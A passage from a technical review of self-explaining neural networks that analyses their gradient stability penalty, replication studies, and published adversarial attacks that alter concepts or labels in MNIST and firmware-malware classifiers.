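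If training drove the penalty to zero throughout a region, then with h(x) = x the scores would equal the ordinary gradient of the output, θ = ∇f. This is an improvement because a given function has only one gradient at each point, whereas many score vectors could give the same total. With learned concepts, zero penalty also determines the scores uniquely wherever the rows of Jₕ are linearly independent. But the scores can still change quickly, because gradients can. For example, if f(x) = √(x₁² + x₂²) and θ(x) = x/f(x), the penalty is zero everywhere except at the origin, where the scores are undefined. Between the inputs (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01), the scores swap from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a change 100 times as large as the change in the input, even though the output is 0.01 at both. One could defend the swap, since each input contains only one of the two features, but the penalty would remain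 zero at both inputs however close together they were.

Property P3 is a condition on a neighbourhood, and a condition on the gradient at a single point is a weak substitute for it. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019) notes that the design assumes the explanation is close to a first-order Taylor approximation, the straight line that matches a function's value and slope at one point. The full version, *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019), adds that such an approximation depends only on the function and the point. It therefore cannot be adjusted to a larger or smaller neighbourhood, which can make the explanation inaccurate and unstable nearby.

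The expanded formula has another gap because it multiplies each score's gradient by the value of its concept. In the example with h = (0.9, 0.2, 0.1), the third score can change nine times as fast as the first for the same penalty, and the score of a concept with value zero can change at any speed without adding to the penalty. Sparsity training favours concept values near zero, so this may be common. These changes have little effect on the contributions θᵢhᵢ, which stay small, but the explanation displays the score itself, and the local Lipschitz estimate includes the full change in the score.

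The penalty and the estimate also respond differently to scale. Enlarging the concepts and shrinking the scores to match lowers the estimate, but it leaves each product hᵢ∇θᵢ, and therefore the penalty, unchanged. In this respect the penalty is the better measure. The difference also means that a network can improve its test result without any change in the penalty it was trained to reduce.

A penalty on the scores' own gradients, such as Σ‖∇θᵢ‖², would discourage score changes that cancel each other out. It would require computing a gradient for every score, 50 of them in the MNIST network with five concepts. It would also be smallest when the scores are constant, which makes the network a linear model over the concepts. Some of the freedom that the 2018 penalty leaves to the scores therefore also lets a SENN outperform a linear model.

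A low penalty is compatible with robust relevance scores but does not imply them, and later descriptions of the penalty tend to claim more than the formula supports. *C-SENN* (2022), which retrains the concept encoder by contrasting examples, keeps the term and states that it makes θ(x) robust to small changes in the concepts. *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks* (2021), which adapts the design to find which time series help predict others, describes the loss as balancing performance with interpretability.

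This derivation shows that the penalty allows such waves, but it is not evidence that trained networks contain them. Nothing in the loss rewards them, and a network may well learn smooth scores because smooth functions are easier to learn. The penalty may also help more in practice than it guarantees in theory.

### What the penalty did in the 2018 experiments

Experiments by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that the penalty helps. They trained an MNIST network without it and gave the network slightly perturbed copies of the same digit. The explanations varied widely and sometimes contradicted each other, so the ambiguity in the scores occurs in practice, and building the explanation into the prediction did not make it stable. A network trained with the penalty, at λ = 0.0002, gave more consistent explanations. However, the comparison is a display of examples, which cannot show how often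 the regularized network still fails.

With the penalty, the explanations for two COMPAS defendants who differ only in the race variable are more consistent. The penalty limits how the relevance scores respond to infinitesimal changes in the input, but the race variable can only switch between two values, so the smoothness must have extended to a full step between them. This is evidence of a useful side effect, although from a single pair. It is not evidence about fairness, because with h(x) = x, two such defendants can have identical relevance scores and the contribution of the race variable will still differ between them if its score is not zero.

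Accuracy was slightly lower with the penalty. On MNIST, the network reached 99.11% with λ = 0 and 98.7% with λ = 1, the strongest setting tested and 5,000 times the value in the display of perturbed digits. Other values of λ gave accuracies in between. On the 10,000 test images, the difference amounts to about 130 mistakes instead of 89, an increase of nearly half. A fairly simple model can already do well on MNIST, so a network can lose much of its flexibility before its accuracy there drops noticeably.

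For COMPAS and a breast cancer dataset, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report a natural trade-off between stability and accuracy as λ changes. They also often saw accuracy rise when they introduced the penalty, which they attribute to ordinary regularization keeping the model from fitting chance patterns in the training data. Both can be true, because a little smoothing helps a network that would otherwise overfit, but too much removes flexibility it needs. On CIFAR-10, a harder test than MNIST, their SENN reached 78.56% accuracy with default settings, which they consider normal for a network of that size. They don't report CIFAR-10 accuracy for different values of λ.

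### Attempts to repeat the results

Omar Elbaghdadi, Aman Hussain, Christoph Hoenes and Ivan Bardarov of the University of Amsterdam wrote a technical report on the design, *Self Explaining Neural Networks: A Review* (2020). They also published their own implementation with a tutorial and a reference manual, *Welcome to SENN's documentation!* (Hussain, Hoenes and colleagues, 2020).

The same value of λ can enforce very different amounts of smoothness in different implementations, so reusing the 2018 values in a new one is not enough to check how much accuracy is lost by making the scores stable. The penalty is a norm of gradients with respect to the input, so if one team scales its pixel values up by a factor of three, the gradients shrink by the same factor and the penalty becomes a third as strong for the same λ. Averaging the penalty over pixels or classes instead of summing it would have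 a similar effect. Plotting accuracy against the measured stability of the scores would be a fairer comparison than plotting it against λ, provided that the concepts had the same scale.

*Evaluating Explainable AI*, a 2024–25 course paper by Gandini and Genoni from the University of Trento, compared a SENN with LIME and Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. It found that the SENN "fails to provide meaningful explanations", while the two post-hoc methods gave more faithful and more interpretable ones. The SENN reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, close to the original's, so the poor explanations did not come from a failure to learn the task. On a confounded version of the dataset, where a SENN's explanations ought to help most, its accuracy fell to 34%, and the post-hoc methods revealed a Clever Hans effect, in which a model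 relies on an irrelevant cue that happens to accompany the right answer.

This is limited evidence against the design. Gandini and Genoni credit the Amsterdam repository, so any flaw in that code could have affected their explanations. They also relied mainly on inspecting the explanations by eye, and they judged whether the explanations were intelligible and faithful, not whether they were stable. Their result bears on stability only indirectly, since relevance scores can be steady and still be useless if nobody can tell what the concepts stand for.

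One proposed remedy for obscure concepts is disentanglement, training the encoder so that each concept captures one independent way the inputs vary. Hussain's GitHub profile, AmanDaVinci, lists a project called DiSENN, short for self-explaining neural networks via disentanglement. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited* covers the same approach in more detail. It argues that an ordinary autoencoder can produce concepts that change discontinuously, mix several properties of the image, or carry information irrelevant to the label.

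Its replacement, VaeSENN, uses two variational autoencoders, which encode an input as a probability distribution instead of a single point and so tend to produce smoother concepts. The first learns aspects of style, such as the slant of the handwriting. Its decoder also receives the correct label, so the style values need not contain it. The second learns the concepts used for the prediction, and its decoder receives the style as extra input. When random noise was added to the concepts, the images decoded from them looked better with VaeSENN than with a SENN, though the post reports no clear advantage in keeping the concepts distinct.

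VaeSENN kept the gradient penalty, and its accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 was comparable to a SENN's for λ from 0.0001 to 1. The post does not test whether the relevance scores became steadier. Disentanglement alone cannot guarantee that, because even with perfectly independent concepts, the scores for each class are free to vary in k − 1 directions.

### What stability costs outside image classification

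A more favourable result comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* trained a SENN to decide which base stations a phone should connect to. Its 13 inputs, such as signal strength, are already meaningful, so the network uses them directly as concepts, with h(x) = x. With λ = 0.001, the SENN's average return over 15 episodes was 1.805, against 1.803 for an ordinary network and 1.428 for the best existing rule of thumb. The ordinary network had the higher median, 1.890 against 1.807, and returns varied by 0.2 or more between episodes, so it is hard to say which network performed better.

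The same study trained several networks with different values of λ and found that the return fell roughly linearly as λ increased. This agrees with the trade-off that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola described. However, the study's stability measure is flawed as evidence about explanations, because the formula given for it divides the change in the output f(x), not in the scores θ(x), by the change in the concepts. In the sine wave example, moving from (1, 1) to (1.05, 0.95) gives a ratio of about 0.6 by this formula, while the corresponding ratio for the scores is about 9. A low value therefore shows that the network's decisions are steady, but not whether its relevance scores are.

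There is some indirect evidence that λ also affected the explanations. The study grouped decisions by how strongly each input favoured the chosen action over the best alternative, a quantity calculated from the relevance scores. Across five networks, the groups became more distinct as λ increased. More regular explanations would produce this pattern, but even when groups are well separated, explanations near their borders can change abruptly.

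The study also added a constant to each action's total. Without one, the relevance scores have to reflect both the network's general tendency to choose an action and the factors affecting that choice in the current situation, which could make the scores noisier. The constant barely affected performance, and the study did not isolate its effect on the explanations.

Plumb and colleagues question whether the SENN's penalty is a worthwhile trade-off. Their alternative, ExpO, works with any differentiable network. For each training example, it samples points from the surrounding region, fits a linear model to the network's predictions at those points and penalises the error of the fit. The size of the region can be chosen. In their main experiments, they standardised every feature and sampled with a standard deviation of 0.5 during training and 0.1 when testing explanations. ExpO would penalise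 the sine wave even for an example exactly at (1, 1), where the SENN's penalty is zero, because the term s(x₁ − x₂) that the wave adds to the output is not linear across the surrounding region.

In a comparison with a SENN, ExpO produced a significantly more accurate model with slightly lower interpretability scores. With a penalty strong enough to make the two models equally accurate, ExpO scored much better on interpretability. In wider tests against normally trained networks, ExpO improved the measures of explanation quality by at least about 25% and often by more than 50%. It also reduced prediction error on three datasets and left accuracy about the same on the others. Training for better explanations therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, and SENNs may lose some of their accuracy because of their restricted form.

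Fitting ExpO's linear model requires at least as many sampled points as there are features, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of features. This is one reason for a less computationally demanding version that varies a single randomly chosen feature at a time. A more important limitation is that ExpO restrains the network's output rather than a set of internal scores. Its explanations still come from LIME or a similar method after training, so they fit the network's behaviour well but play no part in producing the prediction.

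## The concept encoder: changing the concepts while the prediction stays the same

A SENN's explanation pairs each relevance score with a concept value, but property P3 limits only how much the scores can change. Zheng and colleagues built two attacks that exploit this gap, one on a SENN and one on a related network whose relevance scores never change.

### Why nothing holds the concepts still

Training doesn't remove the gap, because the gradient penalty leaves out the part of the network's slope that comes from changes in the concepts. If the scores are constant, the penalty is zero however steep the encoder is.

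The reconstruction loss, if anything, encourages the concepts to change more between images. Suppose the decoder rebuilds two images x and x′ perfectly, and its output never changes by more than M times the change in the concepts. Then the two concept vectors must be at least ‖x − x′‖/M apart, and the loss sets no maximum distance between them. The sparsity penalty discourages large concept values, which slightly limits how much they can change, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola gave it a weight of only 0.00002.

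That leaves the classification loss, which depends on the concepts, as on the scores, only through the totals. In the running example, with the scores fixed at (2, −1, 0.5), the concepts can move from (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) to (1.2, 1.0, 0.5) and the total is still

1.2 × 2 − 1.0 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.65

All three concepts are now clearly present, and the one that counts against the class is five times as strong as before. Any change v in the concepts leaves the total unchanged if 2v₁ − v₂ + 0.5v₃ = 0. The concepts can therefore vary in k − 1 independent directions without changing the total, just as the scores can when the concepts stay fixed.

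A digit classifier has ten totals, which constrain the concepts more tightly but may still let them change without affecting the prediction. The ten probabilities depend only on nine independent differences between the totals. With 12 concepts and fixed scores, these nine constraints leave at least three directions in which the concepts can move without changing any probability. With only five concepts, there would normally be no such direction. But an explanation attack only has to keep the same class ranked first, even if the probabilities change. If that class's total is well above the others, the concepts can move some distance in any direction.

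These shifts in the concepts matter only if small changes to the image can produce them. In an MNIST image, an attacker can change 784 pixels to shift a handful of concept values. If a concept responds to each pixel with a slope of 0.01, changing every pixel by 0.3 in the favourable direction moves the concept by about 784 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 2.35. Only experiments can show how large the slopes are in a trained encoder.

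### A ratio that improves as the concepts get worse

The local Lipschitz estimate cannot detect this kind of instability in a SENN, because for a SENN it divides the change in the scores by the change in the concepts. Suppose one perturbation changes both the scores and the concepts by 0.1, giving a ratio of 1. Another changes the scores by 0.1 but the concepts by 5, giving a ratio of 0.02. The explanation changes far more in the second case, but it counts as 50 times as stable by this measure.

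Even an exhaustive search would not report the perturbations that disrupt the concepts most, because the search favours neighbours where the scores change a lot and the concepts change little.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divide by the change in the concepts because they want the model to behave as a linear function of its concepts. Measuring closeness by the concepts is suitable for checking whether the scores act as coefficients. It is less suitable for their other purpose, giving similar explanations to similar inputs, because a person comparing two nearly identical images sees the images and not the distance between their concept vectors.

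### The attack on the SENN

Zheng and colleagues trained a SENN with 12 concepts on MNIST, using the original implementation. Their attack starts from an image x with label y, such as a 9, and a target image xₜ with a different label, such as a 2. It then searches the allowed neighbourhood of x for an altered image x* that minimises

‖h(x*) − h(xₜ)‖₂ + w · L_y(f(x*), y)

The distance ‖h(x*) − h(xₜ)‖₂ shrinks as the concept values of the altered 9 approach those of the 2. L_y is the ordinary classification loss for the original label, so it grows as the network becomes less confident that the image is a 9, and w sets how much this term counts. The loss discourages a change of label but doesn't prevent one, so their test over the whole dataset also requires the predicted label to stay the same. They run the search with PGD and an L∞ budget of 0.3. The search requires access to the network's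 weights because PGD needs the gradients of both the encoder and the classifier.

In Zheng and colleagues' example, the altered image still looks like a 9 and the network still classifies it as one, but its concept values are now close to those of the 2. Anyone can see that this explanation is odd for a handwritten digit. They point out that the correct interpretation is not obvious in a task such as cancer detection, so a reader would not be able to spot a bad explanation this way.

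The relevance scores hardly moved. This surprised Zheng and colleagues, who had expected the scores to respond as if the network had received a 2, and they leave the question for further work. If both the concepts and the scores matched those of the 2, their products would match too, and the network would classify the image as a 2 (provided it classifies the target correctly). An attack that copies the concepts and keeps the label must therefore leave the scores different from the target's, but this doesn't explain why they barely changed. That is probably partly because a separate network computes the scores, while the attack mostly follows the gradients of the encoder. The gradient penalty may also have helped keep the scores stable.

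In this example, the scores stayed close to those of a 9 and still produced a 9 when combined with concept values close to those of a 2. The label therefore seems to have depended mainly on the scores, which fits the decision by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola to put most of the model's power there. This is awkward if we read the concepts as evidence and the scores as the weight given to each piece, because someone could exchange most of the evidence for another digit's without changing the label. The concepts only approached those of the 2, however, so the remaining difference might still matter. Zheng and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would combine the scores of natural 9s with the concepts of natural 2s and record the labels.

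### How the attack did across the test set

To see whether the 9 was typical, Zheng and colleagues compared three distances between concept vectors for each image in the test set.

| Distance | Measured from | Measured to |
|---|---|---|
| Own-class | the natural image | the nearest natural image with the same label |
| Other-class | the natural image | the nearest natural image with a different label |
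| Attacked | the altered image, with its predicted label unchanged | the nearest target image with a different label |

The own-class distances were much smaller than the other-class distances, as they should be, since two 9s ought to share more features than a 9 and a 2. But the attacked distances were even smaller, so after the attack an image's concepts were typically closer to those of some other digit than a natural image's concepts are to those of its nearest neighbour in its own class.

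The comparison put the attack at a disadvantage by giving it fewer candidates. For the natural distances, Zheng and colleagues checked every pair of test images, so each image had about 1,000 candidates in its own class and 9,000 in the others. For the attack they used only 100 randomly chosen targets, and more targets could only have reduced the attacked distances. However, they count only the closest target for each image, so the result does not show that an attacker can choose which digit the explanation will resemble. Because the attack minimises its distance directly, some advantage over natural images was to be expected, though not necessarily one large enough to make the attacked distances smaller than those within a class.

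Zheng and colleagues do not report how far each image's concepts moved, but their distances give a lower bound. The concepts of an image must have moved by at least its other-class distance minus its attacked distance. For example, if the nearest image of another class is 3 away before the attack, and the attack brings the concepts to within 0.5 of a target in another class, they moved by at least 2.5. Since the other-class distances were the largest of the three and the attacked distances the smallest, the concepts of a typical image must have moved a good part of the way to another class.

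Unlike the Lipschitz estimate, this comparison does not depend on the scale of the concepts, because all three distances come from the same network. However, it lacks a control with random noise of the same size, so it cannot show whether the concepts move this far only under a deliberate search or also under ordinary disturbances.

### A network whose scores cannot move

The second attack is on PrototypeDL, a prototype network that Li, Liu, Chen and Rudin proposed in 2018. It encodes an image, measures the distance from the encoding to each of a set of learned prototypes (15 in this test), and passes the distances through a final layer with fixed weights. It compares the image as a whole, unlike later networks that match parts of an image. Each prototype belongs to one digit, and a decoder can draw it to show what the network compares the image with. In SENN terms, the fixed weights are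 the relevance scores and the distances are the concepts h(x), so a small concept value means a close resemblance.

PrototypeDL uses the same weights for every input, so it satisfies P3 with L = 0 and gets a perfect stability score at every input, regardless of how the distances change.

This attack has no particular target. It tries to move the image away from the prototypes of its own digit and towards all the others. Zheng and colleagues define D(x, y) as the root-mean-square distance from x to the prototypes with label y, and R(x, y) as the same quantity for all the remaining prototypes. PGD, again with a budget of 0.3, then looks for the x* that maximises

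D(x*, y) − a · R(x*, y) − b · L_y(f(x*), y) − c · ‖h(x*)‖₂

where a, b and c are weights. As before, L_y protects the label. The final term penalises large distances in general, and Zheng and colleagues included it because it gave examples that held up better under manual inspection. Without it, the search could presumably raise D by moving the image far away from every prototype, which would look suspicious.

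They print all 15 distances for five digits before and after the attack. The table below gives the smallest ones.

| Input | Nearest prototype of its own digit, before | Nearest prototype of its own digit, after | Nearest prototype of any digit, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 0.94 (a 0) |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.58 (a 2) |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.76 (a 0) |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.51 (a 0) |
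| 7 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.95 (a 7) |

Before the attack, the nearest prototype always shows the right digit. Zheng and colleagues write that after the attack the nearest prototypes show the wrong digits, but by their figures this is true of only four of the five examples. The attack moved the 7 much further from its prototypes, yet the closest one still shows a 7.

The altered explanations also differ in how convincing they are. The distances for the natural 2 range from 0.23 to 2.34, but those for the altered 2 range only from 0.94 to 1.63. The altered 2 is moderately far from every prototype, including the 0, which a careful reader might take as a warning. The 5 is more worrying. After the attack it lies 0.51 from a 0, almost as close as the natural 8 lies to its own prototype, so that distance would not look unusual.

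Across the test set, nearly all natural images were closer, as measured by D, to the prototypes of their own digit than to those of any other. After the attack, the distances to the correct digit's prototypes and to those of the nearest wrong digit had almost the same distribution. The distributions alone don't show how many images were closer to a wrong digit's prototypes.

The predicted label can stay the same because the final layer combines all 15 distances instead of picking the nearest prototype. The probabilities depend only on the nine differences between class totals, so the distances could change in at least six independent directions without affecting any probability. The complete explanation, all 15 distances with their weights, still adds up exactly to the output, so it is as faithful after the attack as before. But the short explanation that makes prototypes appealing, that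 the image is a 2 because it looks like another 2, no longer works. After the attack, it would be that the image is a 2 because it looks like a 0.

*When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) describes two proposed causes in the dispute over why explanation attacks work. One is the irregular shape of complex models' decision boundaries, which lets gradients change direction abruptly. The other is a gap between a model's predictions and the explanations given for them. The paper calls it an open question whether this gap exists in self-explaining models, which learn to predict and explain together. In PrototypeDL, the explanation accounts for the whole final calculation, so there is no gap like the one between a saliency map and its network. The attack still works because many different explanations lead to the same label.

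### How much weight the result can carry

The evidence comes from a short preprint that Zheng and colleagues first posted in May 2019 and last revised in July 2020. It covers one dataset and, as far as it reports, one trained network of each design. It shows the results for the whole test set as box plots and gives no success rate for either attack. This hardly matters for the narrow claim that the concepts can change while the prediction stays the same, because one successful attack is enough to show it for that image. The preprint gives much weaker evidence about how small the perturbation can be and whether other data would give the same result.

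A budget of 0.3 is standard for MNIST. Mądry and colleagues both trained and tested their MNIST networks at this level, but for the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 they used 8/255, about a tenth as much. They also note that a budget above 0.5, which is less than twice the MNIST budget, can turn any image uniformly grey. A change of 0.3 is large enough to see, since a black background pixel can become 30% grey, but a person can still read the digit because dark pixels stay below 0.3 and bright ones above 0.7.

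If an attack is allowed to make visible changes, those changes might include real strokes. When it draws a faint grey 2 over a 9, an encoder that registers some features of a 2 isn't clearly wrong, and the two images are less similar than the stability requirement assumes. *SENNs and Adversarial Robustness* (Pepe, D'Antonio and Dimitrov, 2025) provides some support for this. It examined the gradients that an attacker would follow in a SENN and found that the concept encoder's gradient resembled the shapes of digits or learned concepts, while the gradient of the network that computes the relevance scores looked more like noise. However, it used the encoder's reconstruction loss, not the objective of Zheng and colleagues. Even if the attack does draw faint strokes, one would expect them to raise the concept values slightly, not to nearly the level of a full-strength 2.

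The perturbation may also have been much smaller than it appears. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola standardise the MNIST pixels by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.31 when brightness runs from 0 to 1. Zheng and colleagues used their implementation and do not state whether the budget of 0.3 applies before or after this step. If it applies after, the largest change to a pixel is about 0.09 of the brightness range, and the result is considerably stronger. Pepe and colleagues used a later implementation in which pixel values spanned about 3 units, so they multiplied their budget by 3 to compensate. Repeating the attack at several budgets, with the scale stated, would resolve this doubt and the one about visible strokes.

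Few later studies have tested a SENN's concepts in this way, and none of those discussed here repeats the attack on other data. When Pepe and colleagues reviewed earlier attacks designed for concept-based networks, they named only two. One was by Zheng and colleagues, and the other was in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022), which mentions SENNs but reports experiments only on concept bottleneck models. Pepe and colleagues used MNIST again, with five concepts, and measured the loss of accuracy but not the change in the concepts. *Intrinsic Explanation Stability under Adversarial Perturbations in Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, by Georgiades, Ioannou and colleagues, used other data, images made from the firmware of connected devices, and found that the concepts stayed closely aligned, but its attacks aimed to change the label.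 This does not contradict the earlier result, because an attack that doesn't try to change the concepts may well leave them much as they were.

*A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning* (Sinha, Xiong and Zhang, 2024) gives the best indication of how SENN concepts behave on harder images, without using any attack. It measures how many concepts two images of the same class share, as a fraction of all the concepts found in either. For a SENN, the average was 0.81 on MNIST, 0.61 on photographs of house numbers, and between 0.21 and 0.31 on two collections of everyday objects in photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art. The set-up probably explains part of the drop, since the networks were trained mainly on one style of image and tested on another, and they had one concept per class, which meant 65 or 126 concepts for the everyday objects instead of ten. Adding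 training terms that reward consistent concepts within a class raised the figures for the everyday objects to between 0.47 and 0.71.

These low figures would complicate repeating the attack on such data. Zheng and colleagues judged the altered images against the distance between natural images of the same class. This is a demanding standard on MNIST because the concepts of two 9s are so alike. Where two images of the same kind of object share only a quarter of their concepts, that distance could be large, and an attack could meet the standard without changing the explanation much. A test on harder images would need to report how far each image's concepts moved from their starting values.

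## The aggregation step: when the prediction changes and the explanation hardly does

An attacker can also do the reverse and change the label while the explanation looks much the same. The aggregator g, which turns the concepts and relevance scores into a prediction, is usually a plain sum with no weights of its own. A change to the image can therefore affect the totals only through the concepts and scores, so if the label changes, some of those numbers must have changed too.

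In a SENN, the complete explanation, meaning the concepts and the scores for every class, must change when the label changes, but the change can be too small for a reader or a similarity measure to detect. Post-hoc explanations don't have to change at all. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that forces a chosen wrong label while the explanation still highlights the part of the signal that supported the original one.

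### How a small shift changes the label

Suppose a network has two concepts and two classes, A and B. For some input, the concepts are h = (1, 1), and the relevance scores are (5, 4) for A and (4, 4.9) for B. A perturbation then moves the concepts to (0.9, 1.1) without changing the scores.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total for A | 5 + 4 = 9.0 | 4.5 + 4.4 = 8.9 |
| Total for B | 4 + 4.9 = 8.9 | 3.6 + 5.39 = 8.99 |
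| Predicted class | A | B |

The label changes even though neither concept value moves by more than 0.1. The cosine similarity of the two concept vectors, which compares only their directions, is 0.995 out of a maximum of 1.

This small shift changes the prediction because of its direction. A's lead over B is h₁ − 0.9h₂, which starts at 0.1. The shift lowers h₁ and raises h₂, and both changes reduce the lead, which ends at −0.09. If both concepts had risen by 0.1 instead, the concept vector would have moved just as far, but A's lead would have grown to 0.11. Attacks on ordinary networks also rely on direction. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) found that adversarial examples shift a network's internal features unusually far along the difference between two classes' weight vectors.

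How much the explanation appears to change depends on which class the reader looks at. A SENN normally displays the scores for the predicted class, so when the prediction changes, the display switches from A's scores to B's. The displayed contributions change from (5, 4) to (3.6, 5.39), with a cosine similarity of 0.953, and the second concept becomes more important than the first. If the reader keeps looking at class A, the contributions change from (5, 4) to (4.5, 4.4), with a cosine similarity of 0.995, and the first concept remains more important.

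In both cases, each concept counts strongly for both classes, which helps an attacker. Vadillo and colleagues note that an explanation that fits the true class may increase a person's confidence in the model but also risks visibly conflicting with the wrong label. An ambiguous explanation that fits both classes avoids this conflict.

The predicted label can change even when the similarity is exactly 1. If the concepts stay at (1, 1) while the perturbation shrinks A's scores by 1% and enlarges B's by 1%, the totals become 8.91 and 8.99, and the prediction changes from A to B. The similarity is still 1 because each class's scores point in the same direction as before.

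### The attack on a firmware classifier

Georgiades and colleagues measured this effect in 2026 on a SENN that detects malicious firmware, the built-in software of connected devices. They used 38,887 files, of which 38,073 were benign, 711 were malware and 103 were "hackware", meaning security tools that antivirus programs may flag. They converted the first 1,024 bytes of each file into a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels.

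Their SENN had eight concepts and one relevance score per concept for each of the three classes. Unlike the 2018 design, it computed the concepts and the scores from the same convolutional layers. Its training also minimised only the classification loss, without the gradient penalty meant to provide stability, so any stability they found did not come from that penalty.

The experiments used three attacks on the network, all designed to change its predicted label. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) took a single step that changed every pixel by the full budget in the direction that increased the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) took ten smaller steps, and MI-FGSM took ten steps that also carried over momentum from earlier ones. The largest budget was ε = 4 in the L∞ norm, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

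Without an attack, the SENN classified 99.38% of the test files correctly. The table shows its accuracy at the largest budget, with the average cosine similarity between the clean and attacked versions of each part of the explanation.

| Attack | Accuracy | Concepts | Relevance scores | Contributions (score × concept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 10.4% | 0.986 | 0.993 | 0.973 |
| PGD | 3.1% | 0.978 | 0.992 | 0.957 |
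| MI-FGSM | 3.1% | 0.976 | 0.992 | 0.953 |

Accuracy collapsed on the common benign class as well as the rare classes, although Georgiades and colleagues report that the rare classes were affected disproportionately. About 98% of the files are benign, so for accuracy to be 3.1%, PGD must have made the network mislabel at least 97% of the benign files.

Georgiades and colleagues conclude that the attacks mainly affect the aggregation and leave the learned concepts intact. The claim about aggregation is hard to accept as stated, because their aggregator is a sum and the attacks changed only the image. A better reading is that the concepts and scores moved modestly, in the directions that decide the label. Even "modestly" understates the change in the concepts, since a cosine similarity of 0.978 means the distance between the two vectors is at least 21% of the original's length. In the two-concept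 example, a shift of 10% was enough to change the label.

The figures for the contributions probably also understate the change a user would see. The study defines the explanation for the correct label, y, rather than the predicted label, ŷ, so it seems to compare the reasons for the correct class before and after the attack. Once the label had changed, a user would instead see the reasons for the wrong class, much as the display in the example switched from A to B.

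### What the controls show

The first control was an ordinary convolutional network with the same convolutional layers and almost the same number of parameters (70,467, against the SENN's 70,368). Under PGD it kept 46.0% accuracy, and its internal features had a cosine similarity of 0.990, compared with 0.978 for the SENN's concepts. The two similarities describe different layers, so the small difference means little. But the ordinary network was at least as stable by this measure, even though it has no built-in explanation, and Georgiades and colleagues accept that high similarity is not specific to SENNs.

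The same control shows that the measure reveals little about predictions. Under FGSM, the ordinary network kept 64.8% accuracy with a similarity of 0.9897. Under PGD, its accuracy was 19 points lower, yet the similarity was marginally higher, at 0.9901. Other similarity measures can also miss a drop in accuracy. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a test in which researchers removed components from a network's internal values. CKA, a popular measure, still indicated high similarity after accuracy had dropped by more than 15%.

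As a second control, Georgiades and colleagues compared the SENN with post-hoc methods. To make the explanations comparable, they projected the SENN's explanation back onto the 1,024 pixels by multiplying each concept's contribution by that concept's gradient with respect to the image and summing the results. Under FGSM, the only attack in this comparison, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were more stable than the SENN. Grad-CAM, which marks the image regions that most influence a network's late convolutional layers, was the least stable.

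This reverses the ranking from 2018, when SENNs were more stable than every post-hoc method tested. The missing gradient penalty and the projection may both be part of the reason. The projection brings in the encoder's gradients, which can change abruptly even where the concepts change smoothly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients average over many altered inputs, which tends to smooth out such jumps. The result is therefore weak evidence about the explanation a SENN displays, which consists of concepts and not pixels, but it does count against any general claim that built-in explanations are more stable than post-hoc ones.

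Georgiades and colleagues also deleted concepts from clean files to test whether the network uses the stable concepts. They ranked the eight concepts in each file by the absolute size of their contributions. Deleting the top concept cut accuracy from 99.38% to 7.92%, and deleting the top two cut it to 2.29%. Deleting the lowest-ranked concept left accuracy at 98.29%. The predictions therefore depend on the concepts ranked highest in the explanation.

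The reverse test is less convincing. With only the top concept present, accuracy was 98.20%, but a program that called every file benign would score 97.91%. A concept that favours "benign" would nearly produce this result even if it carried no information about malware.

### Why this does not contradict the attacks on concepts

These attacks targeted the label, unlike those by Zheng and colleagues. Once a modest shift in the right direction increases the classification loss, disrupting the concepts further does not help the search.

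*FDA* (2019) shows the same contrast in an ordinary image classifier. It reconstructed images from the network's internal features to see what information they retained. After a PGD attack on the label, the reconstructions closely resembled those from the clean image. After an attack on the features themselves, much of the clean image's information had disappeared from the later layers. However, label attacks can also change explanations. On one artificial dataset, Wang and colleagues found that ordinary PGD disturbed the explanations far more than random noise did. The high similarities on firmware may therefore not hold for other networks or data.

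Cosine similarity also misses some of the change because it ignores vector length. Georgiades and colleagues measured distance too, and found that the concepts drifted steadily further as the budget grew. If one concept is much larger than the rest, the similarity depends mostly on that concept. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, although the second concept has gone from supporting the class to opposing it. The deletion test suggests that many firmware files have one such dominant concept.

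A similarity of 0.978 is also hard to interpret without knowing how similar two unrelated files are. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) addresses this problem for language models' word vectors by subtracting the average similarity of random word pairs. A score of 0.99 for the same word in two sentences would mean nothing if random pairs also averaged 0.99. Georgiades and colleagues report no such baseline. In the two-concept example, the relevance scores for A and B, which support different labels, already have a similarity of 0.978.

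The baseline may well be high for these data. *A Survey of Machine Learning Algorithms for Detecting Malware in IoT Firmware* (Larsen, MacVittie and Lilly, 2021) examined the same collection and found that the classes were practically impossible to tell apart by eye, but that simple methods could separate them almost perfectly. This suggests that small, consistent differences decide the label. If the concept vectors of clean malware and clean benign files are also nearly parallel, an attack could change a file's predicted class and still score close to 1. Comparing the concepts of attacked benign files with those of real malware would settle this.

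About 98% of the files are benign, so the average similarity almost entirely reflects them. This imbalance can also distort what a network learns. One of the networks that Larsen and colleagues trained labelled every file benign until they balanced the classes. Georgiades and colleagues trained their SENN with a single random seed, so the spread they report shows variation between files, not between training runs. A second run might learn different concepts or resist the attacks better.

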